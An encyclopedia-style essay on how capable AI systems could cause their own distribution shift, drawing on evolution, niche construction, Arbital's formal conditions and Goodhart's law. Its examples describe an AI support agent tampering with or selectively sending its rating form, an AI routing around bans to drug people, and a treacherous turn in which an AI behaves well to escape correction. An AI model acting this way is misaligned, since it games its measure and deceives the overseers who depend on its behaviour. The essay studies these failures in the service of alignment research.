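# Self-induced novelty as capable AI changes its own environment and options

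## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A self-generated distribution shift is a change that a learning system causes, through its own actions or inventions, in the situations it meets. Researchers discuss it mainly in connection with AI alignment, the match between what an AI system is motivated to do and what its developers intend. Developers train and test a system on situations that already exist or that they can think up. A capable enough system may later create other kinds of situations, and good test results may be a weaker guide to how it will behave in them. The usual example is that natural selection acted on people for a very long time before they created cities, contraceptives and computers.

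### How training compares with natural selection

An AI model of the current sort is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together determine what output follows from a given input. Developers pick a body of examples or tasks, along with a loss function, a formula that scores how far each output falls short. The training algorithm, gradient descent, computes for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. With θ for the parameters, η for the size of the step and L(θ) for the average loss on the chosen examples, one step is

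θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

and training consists of a great many such steps. L averages over the chosen examples and nothing else. The range of situations in those examples, with their frequencies, is the training distribution. A situation outside it has no effect on the parameters during training, though the finished model will still do something when it meets one. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers a fair rule of thumb: training a model to do X in circumstance Y mainly makes it likelier to do things like X in circumstances like Y. A lot hangs on how far "like" stretches.

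Natural selection also works through many small corrections. Organisms vary in their genes, and variants that leave more copies become more common. Selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared this process with AI training in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. Selection applied one simple criterion to human ancestors for a very long time, yet humans do not try to maximise their genetic fitness. They have hunger, sexual desire and a taste for sweetness. Each of these is a proxy, which is something a creature or system pursues that went along with the intended goal during training but can later stop doing so. Yudkowsky infers that heavy training on an exact loss function need not produce a system that pursues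 what the loss function measures.

### Changes from outside and changes from within

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system learned from and those it later encounters. Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will default. Then a recession puts borrowers out of work, and an applicant's record no longer predicts repayment as it did before. This is an external distribution shift because the bank's model did not cause the recession.

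The same model can also cause a shift in an ordinary year, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes. The lender charges more interest to people whom the model rates as risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. If a different model had rated those people as safer, some would have received cheaper loans and repaid them. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which treated the phenomenon mathematically, lists many related cases, such as traffic forecasts that alter traffic.

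*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, writes D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss on the initial distribution, before deployment. After deployment, the average loss on D(θ) is what matters, and θ affects it through both the model's errors and the distribution on which the model makes them. The parameters that are best for the initial distribution will therefore usually not be the best after deployment.

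So self-generated shift is common, at least in this mild form. It is mild because the lender's model still receives only loan applications. The alignment argument concerns systems that could add new kinds of things to the world. That is closer to niche construction in biology, where organisms alter their surroundings and so change the selection acting on them and their descendants.

### The argument in steps

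1. Training fits a system's behaviour to a range of situations.
2. A sufficiently capable system invents new things, accumulates its inventions and builds with them.
3. Its inventions and constructions produce situations outside the range that it was trained on.
4. Developers cannot sample those situations in advance.
5. Therefore good behaviour in training is weaker evidence about the system's later behaviour than about its behaviour in more situations of the trained kind.

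The claim about fitting is close to a description of what gradient descent does. How narrow the fit is remains an empirical question, and models clearly do apply some of what they learn to unfamiliar cases.

The premise that capable systems will invent, accumulate and build is the argument's most empirical one. It is true of humans, but for AI it was still a forecast when Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, published *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025). Byrnes breaks open-ended progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. He points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved without human games because a built-in simulator could judge every outcome perfectly. Byrnes thought that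 the AI models then on public release did not combine all three processes to any significant degree. He also warned that this assessment could quickly become outdated, so anyone using the premise now should test it on current systems.

Once a system invents things, some situations will almost by definition fall outside its training distribution, because the training examples could not have included a device that nobody had made. But novelty of this kind is easy to produce, since a new typeface is as absent from old data as a new drug. Whether the new situations differ in ways that change the system's behaviour is again an empirical question.

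The premise about sampling is mostly conceptual, because anyone who could list in detail what a system will invent would already have done much of the inventing. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a powerful AI searches among options that people do not consider, so people cannot foresee all of them. He grants that developers with good foresight could provoke and study some future problems early, in the laboratory, but doubts that they would anticipate every dangerous one. The premise is easiest to defend in a weaker form, which says that developers can sample some of the situations but will not know what share they have missed.

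The last step rests on a statistical point. *Context disaster*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, explains it with two barrels. Random draws from one barrel can give a guarantee about further draws from that barrel, but not about draws from the other.

Suppose developers draw 10,000 test situations at random from one source and see no bad behaviour. Standard statistics let them conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on further draws from that source is at most about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose that 5% of the situations the system later meets come from somewhere else. The tests place no limit on failures there, so the best overall guarantee is a failure rate of at most about 5%, well over a hundred times the earlier limit. The system might still behave perfectly well on the new 5%, but the people relying on it would need other reasons for thinking so.

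Losing a guarantee also doesn't mean losing all evidence. Arbital notes that similar barrels can inform us about each other, and that nobody seriously worries that electrons had a different mass before 1 January 2017. Doubting this kind of inference requires a particular reason to suspect that the barrels differ in a way that matters. For AI, the main candidate is that a more capable system chooses from a larger option set, meaning all the courses of action it can find and carry out at a given time. The same motives may select something quite different from the larger set.

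### From the "sharp left turn" to a self-generated shift

*AGI Ruin* contains most of the ideas in this argument, though it does not separate them. Yudkowsky describes a shift from safe training conditions to dangerous real ones, a shift from lower to higher intelligence that opens up new options, and the human case, in which technology such as contraception arrived in one fast burst. On his account, human behaviour broke away from genetic fitness only some time after people took up farming, when many of the assumptions that had held in the ancestral environment failed at about the same time.

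In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares named the expected transition the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company whose systems pursue objectives stated in English across many games and simulations, let certain characters remove them from play, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the systems become competent far outside their training, in domains "that allow for significant reshaping of the world", but their good conduct does not carry over. Soares and Yudkowsky give much the same reason for this difference. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which provide a correction in any domain. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matched the developers' intentions only on the training cases. The argument is theoretical, with one historical illustration, and nobody had observed the transition in an AI system when they wrote.

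Yudkowsky and Soares still use the illustration in their 2025 book, pointing to the human craving for ice cream and Doritos, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Byrnes singled out the part of the process that the learner causes and called it a "self-generated distribution shift". He describes the shift as a combination of new knowledge, new understanding and new options. This is different from an AI becoming cleverer. People can do vastly more than they could 100,000 years ago, though their brains are much the same.

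### The story of Ev

Byrnes does not much like evolution as a model of AI development. He accepts it as proof that a learning process can have certain results, but thinks it differs too much from the probable training of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can work out new things in any domain, to support detailed lessons. Pope had objected on similar grounds. Natural selection adjusts genes, the genes help to set up a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain takes about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of selection, conservatively assuming two updates a second over twenty years. Byrnes prefers to compare training an AI to the learning within one human life. In this comparison, the genome corresponds to the code that developers write, and evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few of the code's settings.

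So he replaces evolution with Ev, a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives to steer it. Pain discourages injury, sweet food is rewarding when they are hungry, and novelty and beauty encourage them to explore. She tests groups of them in the Africa of the time, adjusts the design until they behave much as she wants, then leaves and returns in 2025.

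If evolution were a designer checking on humans today, she would find people eating ice cream and exploring video game landscapes from indoors. Some have changed her design directly by taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, or hormonal birth control because they dislike how she arranged reproduction. Hardly anyone wants genetic fitness for its own sake. If they did, men would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. This was equally true when she tested humans, but it did little harm then. The consequences grew as people gained the power to remake their surroundings.

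In Byrnes's story, Ev had earlier designed wasps, trees and much else, and had sometimes found that their environment had changed unexpectedly. Usually the climate had cooled or a new species had moved in. Occasionally the creatures had caused the change themselves, for example by burrowing until the soil changed, but none of them surprised her nearly as much as humans did.

Changing the story has two advantages. First, Ev has intentions and foresight, as developers do, so the complaint that evolution was never trying to achieve anything no longer applies. Second, Byrnes stipulates that genes barely change in the interval, so the design stays constant while the world changes, which isolates the shift that the learners caused. The story adds no new evidence, though, because Ev's surprises are drawn from human history, which is still a single case. Byrnes also makes clear that Ev could be surprised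 without being disappointed. He summarises other writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, as replying that people still have children and are far from extinct, so Ev might be fairly content. He answers that readers can give a fictional character any goal they like, and he bases his argument on her failure to predict what happened.

One of Pope's objections still applies after the rewriting. Modern people grew up with supermarkets rather than learning in ancient Africa and then encountering them, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs in different surroundings. This limits what Ev's story can show about a model whose parameters stay fixed after release. The story is a much better fit for a system that keeps learning, or for a line of successors that learn from scratch, in a world that earlier systems have altered.

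### What developers can do that Ev did not

The objection is that Ev walked away for 100,000 years, but developers do not have to. They choose the data, watch the system at work, and can retrain it when it meets something new. The argument depends on situations that nobody can sample in advance, but developers do not need advance samples if they sample these situations as they appear and correct the system before much has gone wrong.

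Pope lists what a developer would have to do to repeat evolution's result by the same mechanism: build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision or limits. He thinks no sane developer would do this. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeding is a closer comparison than evolution, because breeders shape their animals' environments much as developers decide what text a model reads. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that models learn early on from a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, whereas nothing in the ancestral environment gave early humans the concept of genetic fitness.

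Pope goes too far when he concludes that evolution should carry no weight in forecasts about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), replies that the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from historical precedent, because the mechanism never matches exactly. The core of Pope's objection holds without that conclusion, and the pessimists acknowledge it. Soares concedes that humans have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee trouble and adjust the AI's training. Byrnes expects little assurance from tests before release, but he calls supervision during operation "a bigger deal" that really changes the picture. He doubts whether people will still supervise closely once AI systems make discoveries by themselves, faster than anyone can work out what those discoveries make possible.

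## How humans made the world they now live in

### Niche construction in animals

Biologists studied creatures that change their own surroundings long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The conventional account of adaptation runs in one direction: the environment sets the conditions, and selection shapes organisms to fit them. In essays from the 1980s, the biologist Richard Lewontin objected that organisms shape their environments too. He expressed the disagreement in equations. With O for an organism's traits and E for its environment, the one-way account is

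dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

The traits change in a way that depends on the environment, but the environment changes for reasons of its own. Lewontin replaced the second line with

dE/dt = g(O, E)

so that the environment also depends on the organisms living in it. An external distribution shift fits the first version, and a self-generated one fits the second.

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman built this idea into niche construction theory. Their broad definition covers any change that organisms make to their own or each other's niches through metabolism, activity or choice, whether or not it helps the organism that makes it. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of seabird droppings that turn island scrub into grassland. Even the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal counts.

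The beaver is a more familiar case, which Laland and Brown (2006) discuss in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*. A beaver dams a stream and creates a lake, which alters the flow of the river, the movement of nutrients, the rate of decay and the plants along the banks. Young beavers grow up beside the lake, so they inherit it along with their parents' genes. Theorists call this ecological inheritance. Selection in the new environment can favour different versions of traits unrelated to dam building. Laland and Brown infer this effect on selection from the size of the ecological change and do not report measuring it in beavers. Mathematical models show that such feedback can cause a population to keep evolving after the original selection has stopped, or to respond only after a delay.

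Biologists disagree about whether niche construction calls for a new theory of evolution. Scott-Phillips and colleagues wrote their paper as a collaboration between opponents, Laland and four sceptics. Both sides accept that organisms alter their surroundings and that selection may change as a result. The sceptics compare an altered habitat to a new climate, because both affect which genes do well through ordinary natural selection. Laland answers that genes or learning guide niche construction, so it can push an environment into states that would hardly ever arise otherwise. The argument about AI depends only on what both sides accept, but Laland's answer is still relevant because past records are a poor guide to conditions that nobody had yet built.

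### Milk

Dairying shows the same sequence in people. Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. Digesting lactose depends on an enzyme called lactase, and genes influence whether lactase stays active into adulthood. The gene variants that keep it active are common in populations with a long history of dairy farming.

That correlation does not show whether dairying or the variants came first. Laland and Brown cite a comparative analysis by Holden and Mace, which found that dairying began in societies where most adults could not digest lactose, and that later generations grew up in surroundings where the ability was an advantage. Biologists had long favoured the opposite view, that the variants spread first and milk-digesting adults then took up dairying. Dairying could begin without a gene for it. Laland and Brown point out that a person's lactase genes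 do not lead them to herd cattle and cannot be used to predict who will.

*Niche construction, biological evolution, and cultural change* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2000) says that evolutionary theory had traditionally recognised only two ways for culture to affect human genes: by causing mutations, or by changing people's chances of surviving and reproducing. Dairying worked in the second way, and its effect lasted because each generation inherited the herds and the know-how.

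The speed of the genetic response matters for the comparison with culture. Archaeologists usually place the start of dairying roughly 9,000 years ago, which is about 360 generations of 25 years. Suppose the variant leaves 1 + s times as many copies per generation as its rival. The ratio of one to the other then grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. Going from 1% of all copies to 70% multiplies that ratio by about 231, so the number of generations required is

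t = ln 231 / ln(1 + s)

An advantage of 1.5% gives about 365 generations, or roughly the whole period since dairying began. An advantage of 5%, which is very strong selection, gives about 112 generations, or 2,800 years. These rough estimates leave out chance, migration and how paired copies of a gene interact, and the true advantage must have varied from place to place. Still, they suggest that one useful variant needed thousands of years to become common.

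### Why humans went further

Learned habits affect selection in other animals as well as humans. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos learns, without a teacher, to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine. Laland and Brown report that, because of this habit, selection on the finch's beak now favours tool use over pecking wood. Some animals also have traditions, such as the local song dialects of chaffinches. Human culture is much more powerful, probably because it is cumulative.

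Byrnes's three ingredients of open-ended progress help explain the difference: generating ideas, selecting among them, and accumulating the successes without a fixed limit. Natural selection has all three because organisms vary, some variants work better, and later variation builds on earlier success. Human culture goes through the same process with ideas.

The cycle runs faster on ideas partly because people can select them in two ways. They can test an idea against new evidence, as natural selection in effect does with every organism, and they can judge whether it makes sense and fits what they already know. An engineer can reject a bad bridge on paper, whereas natural selection can act on a design only after it exists in an organism. Byrnes thinks this judgement improves with practice, even in fields with no reliable answer key. Accumulation then preserves the gains. In a healthy science,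 the next textbook leaves out ideas that turned out to be wrong, so students start from the corrected version.

Pope attributes most of the human leap to cultural transmission. In most species, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when its members die. Human culture passes some of it on, so the next generation has better material to learn from. Pope thinks culture removed a bottleneck that AI training does not have, so he sees no reason to expect a similar leap from AI. Byrnes accepts the point about transmission but thinks it covers only the first ingredient. A population that copied ideas quickly but judged them badly would spread mistakes as efficiently as discoveries.

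Culture can also create the conditions for more culture. A town can more easily support a school, whose pupils learn how to build better towns. Laland and Brown suggest that human evolution may be unique in how far this loop has gone. As a result, the same species hunts seals in the Arctic, forages on the African savanna and works in city offices. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, also puts human success at more than four orders of magnitude above that of a typical great ape species, measured by something like the number of gene copies. With about eight billion people alive, a factor of 10,000 would correspond to an ape species of 800,000.

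Pope's rough estimate is that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. He starts from his figure of 1.2 billion learning steps in one brain for each step of natural selection. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in shared knowledge, 120,000 steps' worth remain.

Pope's estimate assumes the fraction that survives and treats a brain update as worth at least as much as a round of selection. But even if only one part in ten million survived, culture would still be 120 times faster. The concrete cases are consistent with this. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, and a gene variant with a 5% advantage would barely have become more common in the two or three generations since.

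### The objection that people build what suits them

Cars, hospitals and computers did not exist where human ancestors evolved. Some evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, conclude that people live in modern cities with minds adapted to Stone Age life. Laland and Brown reject the idea that this mismatch is unusually large in humans, which they call the adaptive-lag hypothesis. They accept that every species lags a little behind its environment, because selection takes time.

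Laland and Brown's main reason is that animals do not change their surroundings at random. The thick walls of a termite mound, which are full of fine galleries, keep the temperature inside much steadier than outside, so the larvae develop in conditions that suit them. People do the same with houses and clothing. Good furs let a hunter move to the Arctic without exposing much of his skin to the cold. Where people cannot protect themselves, Laland and Brown expect selection on genes to catch up rapidly, as it did with milk. They therefore think researchers can assume, even when studying industrial societies, that people's behaviour mostly serves reproduction.

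If they are right, the alignment argument has a problem, because it assumes that a capable system's inventions will take it outside the range of situations it learned from. A system might instead use its abilities to keep conditions familiar, and then more power over the world would mean less distribution shift.

Some of the things people build to suit themselves also seem to help them reproduce. A heated house keeps its occupants comfortable and helps them survive to have children. But people choose what to build mainly by what they want, which may not be what spreads their genes. Ice cream satisfies the human appetite extremely well, but appetite is only a proxy for fitness, so people who can manufacture whatever satisfies it don't necessarily increase their fitness by doing so.

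In a 2014 exchange with Laland, sceptics argued that niche construction can lower fitness as easily as raise it. Parasites competing inside one host, for example, may use it up so fast that they kill it sooner. Laland's side replied that selection or learning would eliminate any habit of construction that lowered fitness on average. Selection would eventually do so, but learners give up what disappoints them, which may not be what lowers their fitness. A couple who find that contraception lets them have sex without a pregnancy are not disappointed, and they will probably keep using it. Removing habits that lower fitness is therefore left to selection, which is much slower than learning.

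Laland's side also grants that an activity can be beneficial now but harmful over several generations, and that niche construction is more likely to improve survival or growth than reproductive success. Laland and Brown's claim therefore holds up well for short-term survival but is much weaker for genetic fitness in rich modern societies. Family size is the natural measure for testing the claim about fitness.

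### Fertility and contraception

Byrnes notes that women in most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. The world average is higher; a commenter on Cannell's 2023 post put it at 2.3.

These low birth rates don't settle whether people have abandoned genetic fitness, because fitness measures how well one set of genes does relative to the others in the population. If everybody had half as many children, the population would shrink, but nobody's share of the next generation would change. Byrnes credits Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, with pointing out that a species' average fitness is fixed by definition.

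A better test compares what individuals do with what they could do. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it in *A lot of people want kids*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. Sperm banks pay their donors rather than charging them. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children but did not try. Both examples concern people who pass up large gains in genetic fitness that would take fairly little effort, usually without regret, and neither depends on the national birth rate.

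Contraception suits human drives but lowers the fitness of many people who use it. Selection may eventually correct this. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, reproduces a textbook example with two genotypes, one leaving three offspring and the other four. The second grows from half the population to almost 90% in seven generations. If some people inherited a desire for children strong enough that they had a third more, that trait could spread within two centuries, far faster than the milk variant did. But family size depends heavily on culture as well as genes, so selection would probably act more slowly, and culture would meanwhile have changed people's options again.

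### What the human case shows

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that what people want has diverged from reproductive fitness and will diverge further. The sperm banks are good evidence that it already has. To support the prediction, they imagine that doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery that prevented every illness and left the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually be delighted with it. That is a guess, though a plausible one, and it separates caring about children from caring about genes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares makes the simpler observation that people say they enjoy many things besides passing on their genes, such as art and fine food.

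Sotala disputes the premise that evolution trained people for fitness. Selection favours particular traits, and these can change. Dark peppered moths did better than pale ones when factory soot blackened English cities, and pale ones did better again after the air cleared. On his account, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. A commenter reasonably replies that selection favoured whichever colour helped the moths survive and reproduce, so the colours were not arbitrary.

 

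Sotala's second, stronger argument is historical. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraceptives, often by infanticide, whereas Yudkowsky's account treats contraception as a recent development that broke an old link between sex and children. Sotala quotes an anthropology textbook on the Ache of Paraguay, who killed about a fifth of their children, and on fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, who can put children to work, have larger families than foragers, for whom a small child is a burden to carry. He infers that people have always weighed children against other things. In a 2022 survey he cites, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them.

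This corrects the simple story about contraception, but it doesn't restore the link with fitness. A forager who could carry only one small child may well have raised more survivors by having fewer babies. In a rich country, people with ample food and medicine weigh the burdens of another child in the same way and stop at one or two. The same drives now have different consequences. Sotala agreed when the commenter put this to him. He accepts that a behaviour can outlast its original purpose when the context changes, and that an AI trained towards a goal in one context might depart from it in another. But he denies that human history shows the departure will be catastrophic by default. That seems right, since one species' history can show that a departure is possible but gives little idea of how large such departures usually are.

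Cannell considers human evolution a great success for alignment because there are now billions of people, and he judges by that result rather than by what people think about when they have sex. He also argues that if growing intelligence usually ended in failure, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other clever species that died out. He concedes that if the failure had come early enough, no one would be here to observe it, which weakens this evidence.

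Cannell's critics reply that selection does not favour large populations as such. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours can spread even if every copy of it slightly reduces everyone's offspring, so the species dwindles as the gene becomes more common. Cannell answers that the exact measure is unimportant as long as humans do not come out as failures, by which he means something close to extinction. By that standard he is right so far, and anyone who uses the human case to predict total disaster has to explain why humans are still here. But developers usually want more than survival from an AI system. They want it to do what they intended, and individual people plainly do not pursue their own genetic fitness.

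In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace widens the standard further. She suggests that selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including tools and ideas as well as genes. Humanity might last a very long time and spread to other galaxies, which would be a remarkable success by that standard. But she also sees a large chance that people will wreck this future, so her case is partly a forecast. A strong reply is that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so a species that pursues them need not have absorbed anything from the process that made it. For the same reason, an AI that was very good at continuing to exist would not reassure its developers.

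Another commenter on Grace's post doubts that the question has an answer. For all of animal history, selection favored genes made of DNA. If people one day replace their DNA with something better, that history fits "DNA succeeded" and "any durable hereditary material succeeded" equally well, and evolution had no intention that could decide between them. Developers do have intentions, but their training examples may fit other goals just as well as the one they meant.

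Pope concedes a "near-total misalignment" between human values and genetic fitness. He calls it the predictable result of a process in which genes build a learner that then acquires its own values. His objection that ancestral and modern people are separate training runs is correct about learned values, such as wanting a promotion or a video game.

Innate drives, however, come from genes that spread in a world without ice cream, and those genes still supply the sense of reward that teaches a modern child to like it. A modern person is a new learner with an old reward system, growing up in surroundings that earlier generations built. The closest parallel in AI is therefore a developer who trains each new system with an old reward signal, on data from a world that earlier systems have changed.

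## How new options change what the same motives choose

An AI system can start to choose differently even if its parameters haven't changed since its release, just as people with an old taste for sweetness now choose ice cream. If the system ranks the actions it can find and takes the top one, its behaviour changes when a new action ranks highest.

### Where new options come from

Arbital names two ways an AI can gain options, through greater intelligence and through new material capabilities. A finer division is useful because developers get more warning of some sources of new options than of others.

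An AI can gain new options through invention, which makes new actions possible, such as giving someone a drug that no chemist had made before. It can also gain them by learning about actions that were already possible. In one of Arbital's stories, an AI that is supposed to make people happy reads Wikipedia and realises that giving them heroin would do it.

Resources and permissions, such as a larger budget, robots or a password, are a third source of new options. People usually grant these deliberately, so developers have the best chance of anticipating this kind, at least until a system can acquire resources for itself.

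Unlike new options, new concepts can change which actions count as obeying an old rule. An agent told to call each customer at most once a week might start to think of customers as accounts rather than people, and then call someone with three accounts three times a week. In Arbital's example, developers define "the programmers" as whatever most probably caused the keystrokes at the console. This definition works until the AI takes seriously the idea that a distant superintelligence is simulating it. Arbital reasonably separates such cases from added options, since every action may have been available before.

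A system generates only some of these changes itself, but an upgrade that developers install can affect its choices in the same way as something it discovers.

### The condition, and a worked example

Arbital states the problem formally. V is the true value of an outcome to people, with 0 as the value of never running the AI. U is the AI's measure of outcomes. A policy, π, is a course of action. Π₁ is the set of policies that the AI can understand and devise at an early time t, and Π₂ is the wider set at a later time u. P stands for the AI's probabilities and Q for its programmers', so E_{P,t}[U | π] is the average U that the AI expects, at time t, from following π. The other expectations are defined the same way.

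Let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ with the highest E_{P,t}[U | π], and π₂ the policy in Π₂ with the highest E_{P,u}[U | π]. Arbital's condition, which it calls "more options, more problems", holds when

E_{Q,t}[V | π₁] > 0

E_{P,t}[V | π₁] > 0

E_{P,u}[V | π₂] < 0

At first, the programmers and the AI both expect people to benefit. Later, the AI uses the same U to choose from a wider set of options, and it predicts that people would have been better off without the AI. Neither U nor V has changed. If Π₂ contains everything in Π₁ and the AI's beliefs are the same, the highest available U cannot fall, but the V of the option the AI chooses can.

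Reversing the inequality in the middle line gives a different problem, the treacherous turn, in which the AI already expects its strategy to end badly for people and behaves well in the meantime so that nobody will correct it. Arbital compares this to a con artist who hands over five-dollar bills on Tuesday to win trust for a large transaction on Wednesday. Monitoring an AI's early reasoning might expose this deception, but in the simpler case there is no hidden plan to find, because the bad option has not yet occurred to the AI. Once it does, the AI can forecast the harm, so checking its plans at that point could still work.

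A made-up customer-support agent shows the simpler case. The agent always takes whichever available action brings the highest customer rating.

| Action | Rating (U) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 5 | 3 |
| Fix the fault | 8 | 8 |
| Alter the rating form | 10 | −5 |

At first the agent can only apologise, and the true value of its work is 3. When it learns to diagnose faults, its rating goes up and the true value rises to 8. When it later gains access to the rating form and alters it, its rating goes up again, but the true value falls to −5.

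The earlier improvement makes the later failure harder to expect, because developers would have seen the agent become more useful as it became more capable and could easily have assumed that this would continue. Tests limited to apologies and repairs could not have warned them, because ratings and true value rank those two actions in the same order. An agent whose motives also ruled out tampering would leave the form alone, however highly tampering scored.

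### Why a ban can leave a close substitute

The developers could subtract 20 points for altering the form. That action would then score −10, and the agent would drop it. But suppose the agent can also send the form only to customers who seem pleased, which scores 9 and has a true value of −3. The agent would choose this because it scores higher than fixing the fault. Sending the form selectively cuts the link between service and ratings, which is also why altering the form scored well before the penalty.

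Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer version of the story about the AI that wants people to be happy. Its programmers catch it planning to give people heroin and add a penalty, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it starts researching an unlisted one. After further patches, it considers having a separate machine give people the drug, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign. After the last patch, it goes back to taking out people's rubbish and seems to behave well until it gains new options.

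According to Arbital, this pattern should appear when an AI searches for actions by their consequences, has more options than anyone could list, and lacks a complete specification of what people value. A ban on the centre square would hold in noughts and crosses, because anyone can check the other eight squares. Tax law allows too many arrangements to check them all, so when a government closes a profitable loophole, people often move to the nearest arrangement that remains legal.

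An early example comes from Eurisko, a computer program whose fleet designs Douglas Lenat entered in a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, and they changed places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers rewrote the rule for 1982. According to Lenat's account, which a commenter quotes under the post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of them, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. This is a real case of substitution, though an easy one, since Eurisko had only the rules and nobody had tried to teach it the intent behind them.

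The post proposes teaching an AI the spirit of its rules. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owners forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too. Instead of adding more colours, they could have the robot treat the bans as examples and work out what they have in common. A commenter points out that neural networks often generalise well because training favours simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The reply is that simplicity helps only when the intended rule is the simple one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is also simple and fits all the data.

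Another commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that any sensible developer would build an AI that maximises something and then add penalties to it. The entry's author expects advanced systems to end up searching for a maximum in a rich space even if nobody designs them to. Their disagreement is about how a system will treat a prohibition. A system that treats the ban as a penalty on one action will very likely substitute a similar one, but if it learns why people objected, as a child does after breaking one vase, a single ban may cover most similar actions.

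### Picking the highest of many imperfect scores

The numbers for the support agent were chosen to make ratings fail. For a fairer test, suppose each option has a true value V and an error X, with U = V + X. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system has access only to U and picks the option with the highest U.

Because V and X vary equally, half of any score is true value on average. Write m(n) for the expected largest of n independent standard normals. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages √2 · m(n), and the winner's true value averages half of that:

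E[V of the winner] = m(n)/√2

With 10 options, m(n) is about 1.54 and the expected true value is about 1.09. With 1,000 options, m(n) is about 3.24 and the expected true value is about 2.29. With a million options, the expected true value is about 3.44. In each case, the expected overestimate is as large as the expected true value. As the number of options grows, anyone who takes the scores literally will therefore be more disappointed on average, even though they end up with a better option.

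This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, which covers the normal case. Among options with extremely high scores, the score hardly helps to distinguish better options from worse ones, but their average true value still rises as the score increases.

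So the alignment argument needs more than a gap between U and V. An AI with an imperfect measure could keep doing more good as its options grew, if its errors were like these.

### When very large errors are too common

An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Wealth, unlike height, is heavy-tailed.

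Suppose an option is equally likely beforehand to be good (true value 1) or bad (true value 0). For a score of s, the error is s − 1 if the option is good and s if it is bad. The odds that it is good therefore depend on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the odds are e^(s − 1/2) to 1, which grow without limit as s rises. Laplace errors become rarer by a constant factor for each extra unit, so with a scale of 1 the odds stay at e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. For errors whose density falls as 1/x³, a power law, the odds are (s/(s − 1))³ to 1.

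| Type of error | Chance the option is good, score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law | 77% | 58% | 51% |

If errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is barely rarer than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. A search that finds such options does about as well as picking at random. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for true values with an upper limit. When errors are independent of true value, stronger selection pushes the true value of the chosen option towards the maximum if errors are normal, to a plateau if they are Laplace, and eventually back to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

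Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved similar results for a true value, V, with no upper limit. If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, raising the required score leaves expected V no better than average. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, expected V rises without bound.

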